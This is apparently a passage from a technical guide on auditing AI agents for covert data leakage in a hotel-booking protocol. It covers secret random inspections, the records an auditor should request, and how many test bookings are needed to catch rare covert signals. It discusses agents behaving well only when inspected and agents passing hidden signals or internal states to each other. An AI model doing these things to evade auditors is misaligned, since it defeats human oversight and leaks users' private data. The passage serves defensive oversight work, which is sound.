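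Random inspections can estimate how often an agent breaks the rules. *Blindfold* (2026) describes a scheme in which a secret coin toss decides which sessions the auditor inspects. If the auditor inspects one session in 20, each violation found counts as 20 in the estimate. The agent must not be able to tell which sessions will be inspected, or it could behave well only in those. The auditor must also be able to recognise a violation on inspection, so the scheme suits oversharing better than covert signals.

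### Records to ask for

An auditor of the booking protocol should ask for:

- The protocol's full specification, every version the owner has used, and the calculation behind each claimed limit, including the options counted for each field.
- Each message as the agent proposed it and as the program released it, along with every rejection and who learned of it.
- The times of the user's request, the agent's response and the message's release.
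- The user's stated limits and the hotels and prices on offer at the time, so that the auditor can recount the agent's free choice.
- What private data the assistant had read before each message, since a log of messages alone cannot establish how much they reveal.
- The source of any random draw, and proof that the program had fixed the list of options beforehand.
- Running totals of the bits allowed for each user and recipient, including recipients that belong to the same company.
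- An inventory of the memory, tools, caches and servers that the agents share, with the settings in force.
- The recipient's replies and next actions. Some agents exchange internal numerical states instead of text, and for these *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) proposes recording both the state that one agent passes and what the other does next.
- For each test of leakage, the decoders used, the size of the sample, the false-alarm rate and the number of honest runs behind it. The honest runs should include agents that had the secret and did not signal.

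A program outside the agents' control has to write these records, because an agent that kept its own log could leave things out. The record that links private data to bookings is more sensitive than the bookings themselves. Neither agent should therefore be able to read it, and the auditor should use invented users for routine tests.

The auditor can run these tests in pairs that differ in only one private fact, as Ogundoyin and Ikram did, but randomize the order. With about 400 test bookings, the auditor could measure a decoder's success rate to within 5 percentage points. Measuring it to within 1 point would take about 9,600. But if the assistant sends a signal for only one user in a thousand, 400 bookings would contain no signal about two times in three.
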